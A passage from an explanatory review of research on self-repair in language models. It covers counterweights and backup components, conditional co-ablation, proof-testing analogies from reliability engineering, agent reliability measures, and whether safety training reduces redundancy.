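Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. They claim that no backup switches on when a signal is removed. Instead, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing that signal in the undamaged model, and removing the signal also removes their opposition. They call these components counterweights.

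Deleting a component cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a counterweight, because it shows only the model before and after. If the experimenter weakens the signal gradually, a backup should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise, while a counterweight should change steadily from the start.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They moved the core's signal step by step from its normal value to its value for the twin, and measured the signal's strength with a dose, λ. The dose is 1 in the undamaged model, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict and −1 when it fully favours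 the wrong one. They found that a later component's contribution to the right verdict roughly follows a straight line, which they call the affine law:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. A counterweight has a negative γ. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and so makes losing the core more damaging.

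For one neuron in the Qwen model, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the undamaged model, −1.79 when the core's signal is neutral and −0.63 when it is reversed. The neuron pushes against the right verdict in all three cases, but by 1.16 logits less when the signal is neutral than in the undamaged model. A deletion experiment would record that difference as repair.

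Some counterweights even start to support the right verdict. One Gemma neuron opposed the right verdict in the undamaged model but added about half a logit to it once the core's signal was fully reversed. This fits the same rule, because opposing the core's signal helps the right verdict when that signal points to the wrong one.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 neurons and other directions (fixed patterns that a component can write into the residual stream) that the core's signal could reach. They report that 68 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a direction as following the law if its slope differed reliably from zero, a test that a curved response could also pass. Separately, they fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. A simple curve through the same three doses had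 about a sixth of the line's squared error, and beyond full reversal the responses levelled off. The law is therefore an approximation that holds over a limited range.

Two other problems matter more for the question of backups. The measurements are averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements per model, so they would change gradually even if a backup switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement. The definition of a counterweight is also broad, since any component whose contribution rises as the core weakens has a negative γ, even if it never opposed anything. One Mistral neuron is labelled a counterweight but behaves like a backup that switches on gradually. Its contribution on the fitted line is almost exactly zero in the undamaged model, about 0.10 when the core's signal is neutral and 0.19 when the signal is reversed.

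The experiments also cover only one task and one output token. Ahmad and colleagues chose most of the components because their parameters promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for a whole model. They did repeat the test on the heads in GPT-2 that copy names. Seven of the ten heads that the signal could reach followed the law, all with a negative γ, including five that earlier researchers classed as backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, still describe such heads as dormant backups, because removing the three main heads reduces a margin of 2.57 logits by only 0.28.

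The gradual responses are evidence against cold standby, in which a spare part sits idle until another fails. They better fit load sharing, in which all the parts run together and the others do more when one does less. It is still unclear how much of the recovery comes from components contributing more to the answer and how much comes from components opposing it less.

### Layers that correct each other

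If counterweights exist in undamaged models, opposition between components should be detectable without removing anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such opposition in five of the seven model families they examined. They compared the outputs of neighbouring layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly cancelled the one before. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

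The models learned this during pretraining. In OLMo 7B the pattern was absent 5% of the way through and visible by 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it directly, that one layer produces several possible meanings and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might produce hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might leave only millions.

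To test whether a layer really responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up and down. The later layer's correction grew and shrank almost in proportion, which supports the claim that it always opposes the earlier layer, and does so more when the signal is stronger. But when they removed the earlier layer's output completely, the later layer often produced something similar to what was missing. If it had only been cancelling the earlier layer's output, its own output should have become unrelated to what was removed. The researchers caution that removing a layer's output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the similar output may come from a separate mechanism.

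Correction between neighbouring layers can't explain self-repair in general, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found can also be well beyond the next layer. In Gemma, one core neuron is in layer 28 and a strong counterweight is in layer 38. The two papers have probably found related behaviours of transformers rather than the same mechanism.

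*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for both explanations in one experiment. It used sentences in which the model must supply the correct one of two names. Retrieval heads raise the correct name's logit, and copy-suppression heads later push it back down. When the researchers ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of that, changes in the remaining components supplied 0.51, and LayerNorm accounted for most of the rest.

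The 0.51 is a net figure, so it could include unidentified counterweights as well as backups. But the two groups of heads responded differently when Gupta and colleagues, working with Pythia models, hid the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads and left it in place for the rest of the model. The suppression heads changed their contribution, while the backup heads barely increased theirs or even reduced it slightly. The backup heads seem to respond to wider changes in the model, whereas a simple counterweight could respond to the retrieval heads' output alone.

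### Is it spare capacity?

No engineer designed self-repair, and nobody removes a head from a model in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues remarked that protection against damage that never occurs looks like "a waste of parameters". They suggested, stressing that this was conjecture, that training may sometimes break a component by accident. A network that can cope with the loss would then do better during training, even if the ability is useless afterwards.

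Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had mechanisms dedicated to self-repair. The LayerNorm result made them doubt this, and they warned that much apparent self-repair may be a by-product of pushing a model into a state it was never trained for. They also proposed the iterative inference hypothesis, which would make self-repair a more interesting kind of by-product. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines the contents of the residual stream. If several heads can copy a name, the first one normally does so and adds a signal that the name has been copied. When that head is removed, the signal is missing, so the next head copies the name instead. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they fed its own output back into its input. They also listed evidence against the hypothesis, including tasks that seem to rely on specialised circuits.

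The origin of a spare doesn't affect its value, though, because an accidental spare can prevent as many failures as a planned one. What matters is whether the responses protect the output, and Gupta and colleagues tested this on the name task. They removed about 0.8 logits of the retrieval heads' contribution from each of six Pythia models. Then they did it again while holding the main backup and suppression heads at their normal output, so that these heads could not react:

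| Model size | Contribution removed | Fall in output | Fall with those heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means the output improved. The responses protected the output in every model, although holding the heads fixed also slightly reduced the damage in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The three smallest models recovered everything they lost, while the three largest recovered less than half.

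The mechanism still matters, because a counterweight can produce a large self-repair figure without preserving any of the output. Suppose the weather station has one battery supplying 10 units of power, and a heater uses 7 of them, so the radio gets 3. When the battery dies, the heater stops too. The radio loses 3 units instead of 10, so the formula gives a self-repair of 7, even though the radio has no power left. Language models rarely lose the whole answer this way, since other components usually supply part of it. But a component that only stops opposing the answer can restore no more than it was subtracting. For the suppression heads in GPT-2 XL, that limit is 0.41 logits.

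The mechanism also affects how easily self-repair could disappear unnoticed. Safety training could remove a backup that does nothing in the undamaged model without changing any normal output, but a counterweight is always active, so removing it would shift the model's logits even before any damage. A benchmark that counts only right answers might miss this shift, but a developer who compared the logits could see it. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most self-repair, its loss should be easier to detect than the comparison between Models A and B suggests.

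### What kinds of damage could it help with?

Operators damage their models in ways that resemble ablation. The closest is pruning, which deletes heads, neurons or whole layers so that the model needs less compute to run. Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer digits, which weakens components without removing them. Further fine-tuning could overwrite a component that an earlier skill relied on.

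Researchers sometimes also call it repair when a model recovers from corrupted input or failing tools, though these problems leave every component of the model in place. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines recovery from corrupted text and disables attention heads to test whether that recovery depends on them. A model could have this ability without self-repair in the sense used here, or vice versa.

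Gupta and colleagues come closest to measuring self-repair under a real stressor. They quantised the ten strongest retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits per parameter, which allows only 16 values. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54, so the model made up about two-thirds of the loss. They deliberately used a poor quantisation method to make the damage visible.

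A comparison of models of different sizes, using a better method, found that the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410-million-parameter model to 91% in the 12-billion-parameter one, though not smoothly. In OPT, another family of open models, it rose from 41% to 98% between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. These results cover only two older model families and one task, so they can't support a prediction about the much larger models that companies sell. If the trend continued, those models would have little self-repair of this kind.

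These experiments were also a milder test than real compression. Gupta and colleagues quantised only the retrieval heads and left the components that compensate for them untouched. An operator normally quantises most of the model, so a head and its backup lose precision together, as in a common-cause failure. Their pruning experiment was closer to this because it removed half of all the heads except the suppression heads. When they chose the heads at random, the average repair was around zero.

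Repairing logits also doesn't always prevent a failure. The undamaged Pythia-410M favored the right name by 4.3 logits on average, so losing 1.70 of them would have left the right name well ahead even without repair. On a typical sentence, the repair changed the model's confidence but not its answer. Repair mattered more in GPT-2 XL when the team ablated many more of its retrieval heads. It kept the right name ahead on average, when the wrong name would otherwise have led.

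*Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) cites self-repair in its discussion of why models survive pruning, and notes that Llama-2-70B keeps a high MMLU score after losing 40% of its layers. This result doesn't show that other layers compensated for the missing ones, which may have contributed little to that score in the first place.

To settle the matter, researchers could take several models with equal scores, measure the self-repair in each, compress them all in the ordinary way, and check whether those with more self-repair keep more of their abilities, but nobody appears to have done this.

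## Why can benchmark scores miss a lost backup?

A backup doesn't affect a system's output while the part it protects is working. For example, suppose one weather station has a spare battery that takes over when the main one dies, and another has no spare. While their main batteries work, both stations send the same readings, so someone who sees only the readings can't tell which has the spare. Similarly, two models that give the same answers get the same benchmark score, even if losing a component would harm one more than the other.

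Adding questions to a benchmark can reveal a lost backup only if the main component fails on some of them. A model with a backup might then get an unusual question right that a model without one gets wrong, and this could appear as a small difference in score on a large benchmark.

### What measurements of an intact model can miss

Examining a model's components one at a time may not reveal a backup either. Gong and colleagues proved in their Proposition 1 that a dormant backup and a completely useless component can match on three common measurements taken in an intact model: the component's output, how strongly the logits respond to a slight change in that output, and how much the logits change when a researcher ablates that component alone.

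The proof constructs a small example. A main component supplies a signal, w, that favours the right answer, and a backup supplies the same signal only when the main component is missing:

signal = [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here q is 1 while the main component is present and 0 once a researcher has removed it. In the same way, b is 1 while the backup is present and 0 once it is gone. The model also contains a useless component, whose output nothing later in the model uses. Suppose a researcher has a candidate and wants to know which of the two it is:

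| Removed | Signal if the candidate is the backup | Signal if the candidate is useless |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | w | w |
| the candidate | w | w |
| the main component | w | w |
| the main component and the candidate | 0 | w |

A benchmark score depends only on the top row. Slightly changing the backup's output has no effect in the intact model either, because 1 − q is zero. Removing only the main component would show that the model has a backup, since the signal survives. To identify the backup, the researcher has to remove the main component and a candidate backup together.

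This proves that such a model is possible, but real backups may not be perfectly dormant. The proof also covers only measurements of one component at a time, so a researcher might still identify a backup by comparing components with one another or by studying their parameters.

### Removing the main components first

Gong and colleagues built a method on the bottom row of that table and called it conditional co-ablation. The researcher chooses a main set of components and then takes four steps:

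1. Ablate each of the other components alone and measure how much the model's output changes.
2. Put everything back, then ablate the whole main set at once.
3. With the main set still missing, ablate each of the other components again, one at a time, and measure how much further the output changes.
4. Subtract the first measurement from the second.

growth = effect with the main set removed − effect with the main set present

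A component scores about zero if removing it has little effect in either condition, or if its effects in the two conditions are equal and cancel in the subtraction. A backup scores high because the model depends on it only when the main set is gone. Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect by comparing the logits of every token in the vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability.

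The method needs little computing, even though a backup may matter only when several main components are missing. Researchers don't have to test many combinations, because Gong and colleagues proved that the change in a component's effect already includes all its interactions with the main set, however many main components each interaction involves. Scoring the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B took them six minutes on a single graphics processor.

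### The backup heads in GPT-2

They tested the method on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Three of these, the name-mover heads, are the main ones that copy the right name in sentences that mention two people. The margin is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and in the intact model it averages 2.57. Earlier researchers had also identified eight backup heads for this task. Removing these heads reduced the margin as follows:

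| Heads removed | Separate effects added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. Removing random sets of eleven heads did about as much damage as expected.

In a real version of Models A and B, A is the ordinary GPT-2 small and B is the same model without its eight backup heads. Their margins on this task are 2.57 and 2.27, so a benchmark that counts right answers might barely distinguish them. Removing the three main heads from both lowers A's margin by 0.28, to 2.29, and B's by more than three times as much, 1.00, to 1.27. Even then, B picks the right name in 71% of the sentences. B lost its backups because researchers deleted them, so the example shows that a hidden loss is possible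 but isn't evidence about whether safety training causes one.

The backups were already partly active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 logits to the margin, and their contribution rose to 1.68 after the main heads were removed. The contribution of the 133 remaining heads changed by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the recovery therefore came from outside the known backups, probably in part from heads that had been opposing the right name. When Gong and colleagues weakened the main heads in steps of 25% instead of deleting them, the model's dependence on the backups rose in almost equal steps, which again fits load sharing better than cold standby.

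To test how well the method finds the backups, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the main set in several ways and computed the AUC of each ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Heads ranked by | AUC |
|---|---|
| effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| best standard importance score for the intact model | 0.665 |
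| effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone | 0.758 |
| growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

The result depends on removing the right heads first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads and picked those that best matched the main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When these trios replaced the main set, the AUC was about 0.40, worse than guessing.

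The gap between 0.665 and 0.941 still exaggerates how little a researcher can learn from an intact model. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the main heads, and that ranking scored 0.93 without removing anything from the model. This result doesn't contradict Proposition 1, because the ranking compares heads with one another. But it means that real backups can be detected in an intact model, at least by someone who already knows which heads they might be backing up. Only four of the eight known backups were in the top eight of the method's own ranking.

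Researchers have a documented list of backups only for this task in this small model. To test the method elsewhere, Gong and colleagues removed main sets for other functions and measured how much worse the model did when one more head could not react. A larger drop in performance went with a larger share of the repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also do not settle how to find the main set. A developer would need one for every ability worth protecting, and finding them is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

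### How engineers find dormant faults

Engineers face the same problem with standby equipment, such as a spare pump, which can fail without anyone noticing. *Reliability* (2024), guidance from the 61508 Association, an industrial safety group, distinguishes diagnosed failures, which equipment reveals automatically, from undiagnosed ones. Finding an undiagnosed failure requires a proof test, in which someone checks whether the standby part works.

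Suppose a standby part develops faults at a rate of r per hour and engineers test it every T hours, repairing whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the part is dead is zero. After t hours it is about r × t, provided that number is small, and just before the next test it reaches r × T. Then it drops back to zero, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. The average lies halfway up a tooth:

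average unavailability ≈ r × T / 2

Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, gives the example of a part that fails at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and is tested every 1,000 hours. On average, it would be dead 5% of the time without anyone knowing. Halving the interval would halve that figure, but testing also causes downtime. If each test takes the part out of service for 25 hours, and one test in a hundred leads to a 60-hour repair, the part is unavailable 7% of the time on average. Under those assumptions the best interval is about 716 hours, because testing more often would add more downtime than it prevented. Tests can also wear a part out, and the people doing them can reinstall it incorrectly.

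A test can reveal only the faults it covers. When Golay adds a 2% chance that the part has a fault the test doesn't cover, the unavailability rises to almost 9%. Testing more often cannot remove the unavailability that such a fault adds.

The timing of tests affects how often a part and its backup are both dead. Suppose each is dead 5% of the time on average. The 61508 Association shows that if engineers test both on the same day, both are dead about 0.33% of the time. This is a third higher than the 0.25% given by multiplying the two averages, because both parts are most likely to be dead at the same moment, just before a test, even though neither affects the other. Testing them alternately, at evenly spaced times, lowers the figure to about 0.21%.

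The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also addressed this problem in 2024 by revising its airworthiness standards to reduce the risk of catastrophe from latent failures in critical systems, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Certification Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024).

The saw-tooth formula needs adjusting for language models. Running a model doesn't change its parameters, so the risk to a backup comes from changes such as another round of fine-tuning, not from hours of use. Suppose each round had a 2% chance of destroying a particular backup, and a developer checked for it only once every ten rounds. By the formula, the backup would be missing about 10% of the time. The 2% is invented, because nobody has measured such a rate.

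Models are easier to test than pumps in that a developer can remove components from a copy without interrupting or wearing out the working model. Once the developer knew what to check, checking every new version would take only computing and staff time.

### How much does a clean result prove?

A backup can pass every test and still be unreliable. If it fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 300 trials, that chance is about 5%. A developer who sees 300 successes in a row can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The general form is the rule of three:

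upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without a failure

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, takes the rule from 1983 work by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 10%. To rule out a model failure rate above 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

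A trial counts only if the model has to rely on the backup, and an intact model may answer 300 questions without needing it. Asking 300 questions after removing the same three heads tests only one kind of damage, so the 1% limit doesn't apply to other kinds.

The limit can also mislead someone who uses it to set a price. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They recommend combining the test results with what is already known, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

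Suppose a failure causes a loss of 1,000 units. Treating the 1% limit as the failure rate gives an expected loss of 10 units for each use of the backup. If the developer instead starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, 300 successes give an expected rate of 1 in 302 and an expected loss of about 3.3 units. Evidence that similar backups often fail would justify a higher estimate. Because the same test results can produce different estimates, a developer who publishes an estimate of the loss from reduced redundancy should also state the starting assumption.

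### When accuracy and reliability differ

Scores can hide differences in reliability even when nobody removes a component. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University studied this in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result each time
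- robustness, or whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or a user rephrases the request
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results

Accuracy can miss differences in consistency. Suppose one agent always solves the same six tasks out of ten, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have an accuracy of 60%. Rabanser and colleagues score each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The steady agent scores 1 on every task, and the erratic one scores 0.04. An operator could give the steady agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the erratic one produced.

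The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web research and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into a fifth of the agent's tool and network calls.

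Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a request without changing its meaning still lowered the accuracy of several models, especially on GAIA.

The newer models' confidence, however, matched their success rates better, particularly in the Claude family, and the newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Most models lost little or no accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, so there is no sign that newer models have generally become more fragile under these conditions.

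The fault test was fairly mild, however. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls would end in a lasting fault, so an agent that made 20 calls would encounter no lasting faults in about two runs out of three. A near-perfect score on this test doesn't show how the same agent would cope with a tool that stayed broken.

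A model can score 100% on a benchmark and still lack robustness if the benchmark covers only normal conditions, just as a weather station with one battery can have a perfect record until the battery dies. Some people might argue that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, since it would be consistent and could safely express complete confidence, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect.

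The Princeton study compares finished models, which differ in size, training data and other ways besides safety training. It doesn't compare the same model before and after safety training, so it cannot show whether safety training made any model more or less reliable. It also didn't remove any components, so it didn't test whether the models have backups for them. An agent that recovers from a server error may simply have learned to try again.

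## Does safety training use up a model's redundancy?

No published study appears to have measured self-repair, or tolerance of damage more generally, in the same model before and after safety training. To test this directly, researchers could ablate the same components in a helpful-only model and a safety-trained copy of it, then compare how much of the output each recovered. They would need many prompts, because Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of recovery varies greatly between prompts.

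The evidence is indirect. Much of it compares a base model with the finished chat model, so it shows the effect of post-training as a whole. Some comes from general instruction tuning with no safety data. The few experiments that isolate safety training mostly examine safety behaviour, not the model's other abilities.

### Sorting a model's units by role

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2026) gives the most detailed accounting. Li and Kim hypothesize that a model that can carry out a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it when to refuse and a few standard ways of refusing. If they are right, a small number of components should be enough.

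They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They ran it on one set of text that exercises general abilities, which they call utility, and another that tests whether it refuses harmful requests. Each unit (a neuron, or the equivalent channel in an attention layer) got an importance score for each set. A unit whose activity hardly varied across a set scored low on it. The scores define four groups:

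- Redundant units score low on both sets.
- Safety-critical units matter much more for safety than for utility.
- Utility-critical units matter much more for utility than for safety.
- Complex units are all the rest, about 71% of the model, and serve both purposes.

Li and Kim tried several cutoffs and checked the groups by pruning them. The last column below shows how often harmful requests succeeded without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation).

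| Units removed | Share of model | Average utility score | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 58.3 | 18% |
| safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9 | 84% |
| utility-critical | 13.3% | 42.7 | 48% |
| redundant | 14.8% | 55.5 | 19% |

Removing the redundant units lowered utility by 2.8 points, so they weren't entirely unused. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the redundant group was smaller, at 6.6% of units, and removing it lowered utility by only 0.4 points.

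### Did the redundant share shrink?

Li and Kim then compared the chat model with Llama-2-7B, the base model that Meta built it from. They sorted the base model's units into only two groups, utility and redundant, because it had not yet learned to refuse. The redundant share was 14.9% in the base model and 14.85% in the chat model. Their figures imply these changes:

| Role in the base model | Role in the chat model | Share of all units |
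|---|---|---|
| redundant | redundant | 12.1% |
| redundant | complex or safety-critical | 2.8% |
| utility | redundant | 2.8% |
| utility | utility-critical | 13.3% |
| utility | complex | 67.9% |
| utility | safety-critical | 1.1% |

During post-training, about a fifth of the redundant units took on a role, but about as many utility units became redundant, so the redundant share stayed roughly the same. This counts against the idea that post-training works by using up redundant units. Nearly nine-tenths of the safety-critical units had previously served utility. Li and Kim use this to explain the alignment tax, which they argue arises because safety takes over units that were already in use.

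Some of the apparent movement is probably relabelling. The base model had no complex group, so a unit that kept its old function and also became active on harmful requests would count as having changed role. Such units could make up much of the 67.9%.

The total might also have stayed stable because of where Li and Kim set their cutoffs. But their method did detect a drop when they fine-tuned the chat model on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. The redundant share fell from 14.85% to 7.44%, mostly because redundant units became complex ones. By this measure, an operator who customises a model may use up more of its redundant units than the original developer did by aligning it.

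It is harder to tell whether these units were backups that could take over if other units failed. A unit that does little on two sets of text could be a backup or could be useless, and Gong and colleagues proved that several standard measurements of an intact model aren't always enough to distinguish the two. Training might have brought some real backups into regular use while an equal number of useless units appeared elsewhere. The redundant share would then stay at 15% even though the model had become more fragile.

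The experiments on self-repair also mostly suggest that components share the load rather than sit idle as spares. Li and Kim's method would class these components as utility or complex units. A unit that now serves both safety and utility might have less capacity to take on extra work after damage, but nobody seems to have tested this. Li and Kim's result is therefore evidence against a loss of idle units, but it provides little evidence about spare capacity in units already in use.

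### Spending redundant units on purpose

Earlier pruning research had found that at least 20% of the parameters in pretrained models are redundant. Li and Kim proposed using these as an "alignment budget". A developer would train only the redundant units and freeze the rest, so that alignment would not take over units that other abilities depend on.

They tried this on the original Llama-7B, using supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, another general instruction dataset. They expected the result to hold for safety training, as one part of alignment, but this experiment did not test it. In the results below, GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, ARC-Challenge of science questions and BoolQ of yes-or-no reading questions:

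| Test | Before tuning | All parameters trained | Only redundant units trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.24 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| MMLU | 32.2 | 37.8 | 33.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.6 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| BoolQ | 75.0 | 79.1 | 76.9 |

Li and Kim conclude that their method achieves the same level of alignment without an alignment tax. The mathematics result supports this, since ordinary tuning lowered the GSM8K score slightly and their method raised it by 4.2 points. But their method raised the MMLU score by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 for ordinary tuning. It also needed twice as many passes through the training data to fit that data equally well.

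All these scores come from undamaged models, so they can't show what the redundant units had been protecting. If an engineer noticed that the weather station's second battery never supplied any power and connected it to a heater instead, the readings would keep arriving until the first battery died. Similarly, using the alignment budget would appear harmless on a benchmark whether the units were useless or were backups. To find out which, researchers would have to damage the original model and both tuned versions in the same way and compare them, which nobody appears to have done.

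Pruning could also damage the new behaviour, since a pruning rule that ignores how a model behaves could easily delete units that came into use during fine-tuning.

### Do tuned models cope worse with damage?

Something like this may have happened in an experiment in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025). Martra pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with about one billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version. In every layer, he removed the MLP neurons whose incoming weights covered the smallest range.

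| MLP neurons removed | IFEval, base | IFEval, tuned | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.4 | 36.4 | 6.6 | 33.9 |
| 40% | 15.2 | 14.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 13.7 | 13.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

At 60% pruning, the tuned model had lost 22.7 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while the base model had gained 3.3. The base model started at only 10.4, so it could not have lost as much, and the tuned model's larger drop alone doesn't show that tuning made it less robust. Both models ended with the same score, so pruning had erased the improvement from tuning but had not made the tuned model worse than the base model. Martra suggests that tuning stored its changes in neurons with a small range of weights, which this pruning rule removes first.

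The base model's improvement is also doubtful. By that stage its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, had risen from about 12 to 323. A model that damaged produces little sensible text, though it can still satisfy some IFEval instructions by accident, such as one to avoid commas. Martra describes the comparison as preliminary because it covers one tuned model and one pruning rule.

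Ahmad and colleagues came closer to the direct test by measuring compensation itself in base and tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they disturbed the core neurons' signal in their true-or-false task, the same components compensated in both versions. The tuned models had therefore inherited this response from pretraining, whether the components are backups or counterweights.

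The size of the response differed, however. For three of the families, Ahmad and colleagues give the share of the lost preference that the compensating components restored:

| Model family | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

This is the best available sign that post-training weakens self-repair. It is stronger than it first looks because the researchers chose the featured components by their response in the tuned models, so they may have missed others that responded in the base models.

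But the shares fell mainly because the tuned models had a stronger overall preference for the right verdict. Mistral's preference grew from 1.8 to 12.4 on the paper's scale. Its strongest compensating neuron also contributed more in absolute terms, with 3.00 in the tuned version and 1.65 in the base version.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. If a model prefers the right verdict by M, and repair restores a share s of whatever it loses, the verdict survives as long as:

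loss before repair < M / (1 − s)

With M at 1.8 and s at 25%, the base version of Mistral could withstand a loss of 2.4. With M at 12.4 and s at 10%, the tuned version could withstand 13.8. The tuned version is far safer if both lose the same amount. If the loss grows in proportion to M, the base version is slightly safer, because it can withstand a loss of up to 133% of its preference, compared with 111% for the tuned version. Which case is more realistic depends on the stressor, and this experiment doesn't settle it.

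The percentages also depend on how researchers calculate them. In another analysis in the same paper, a single neuron in the tuned Gemma model restores 17% of the lost preference on true statements and 25% on false ones, well above the 6–9% in the table. Most of the disturbances pushed the core's signal beyond any value it takes in normal use. The tuned models had also gone through all of post-training, not only safety training.

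*Decoding-Level Taboo* points the other way. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) describes a stress test that stops a model from writing the tokens it would prefer and counts how many of its previously correct answers survive. Under the mildest version, these shares of correct GSM8K answers survived:

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
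| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |

In three of the four families, the tuned model was much better at finding another way to the answer. The difference was small on factual questions, so the advantage seems specific to multi-step reasoning. The test leaves every component in place, and a model can pass it by rewording its written reasoning. The result is therefore evidence about robustness to a disturbed output, and a model could do well with little self-repair.

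Random changes to the parameters are closer to real damage. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models tolerate such changes better. Each model sits in what the paper calls a basin, a region of parameter values where its performance stays nearly the same. Its abilities collapse if the parameters move outside that region. Pretraining creates a basin for basic capabilities, and alignment fine-tuning then creates basins for specific capabilities such as safety, mathematics and coding.

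In these terms, safety training would cause a hidden robustness loss if it left a model nearer the edge of the basin for some other ability, because its benchmark score would be the same there as in the middle. The finding about size contrasts with Gupta and colleagues' finding of less self-repair in larger Pythia models. A model may tolerate small random changes everywhere and still recover poorly when it loses one important component, so neither measurement can replace the other.

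### How much reserve does the safety behaviour have?

Safety training could leave a model's other abilities well protected but give the new refusal behaviour few backups. The evidence for this possibility is stronger.

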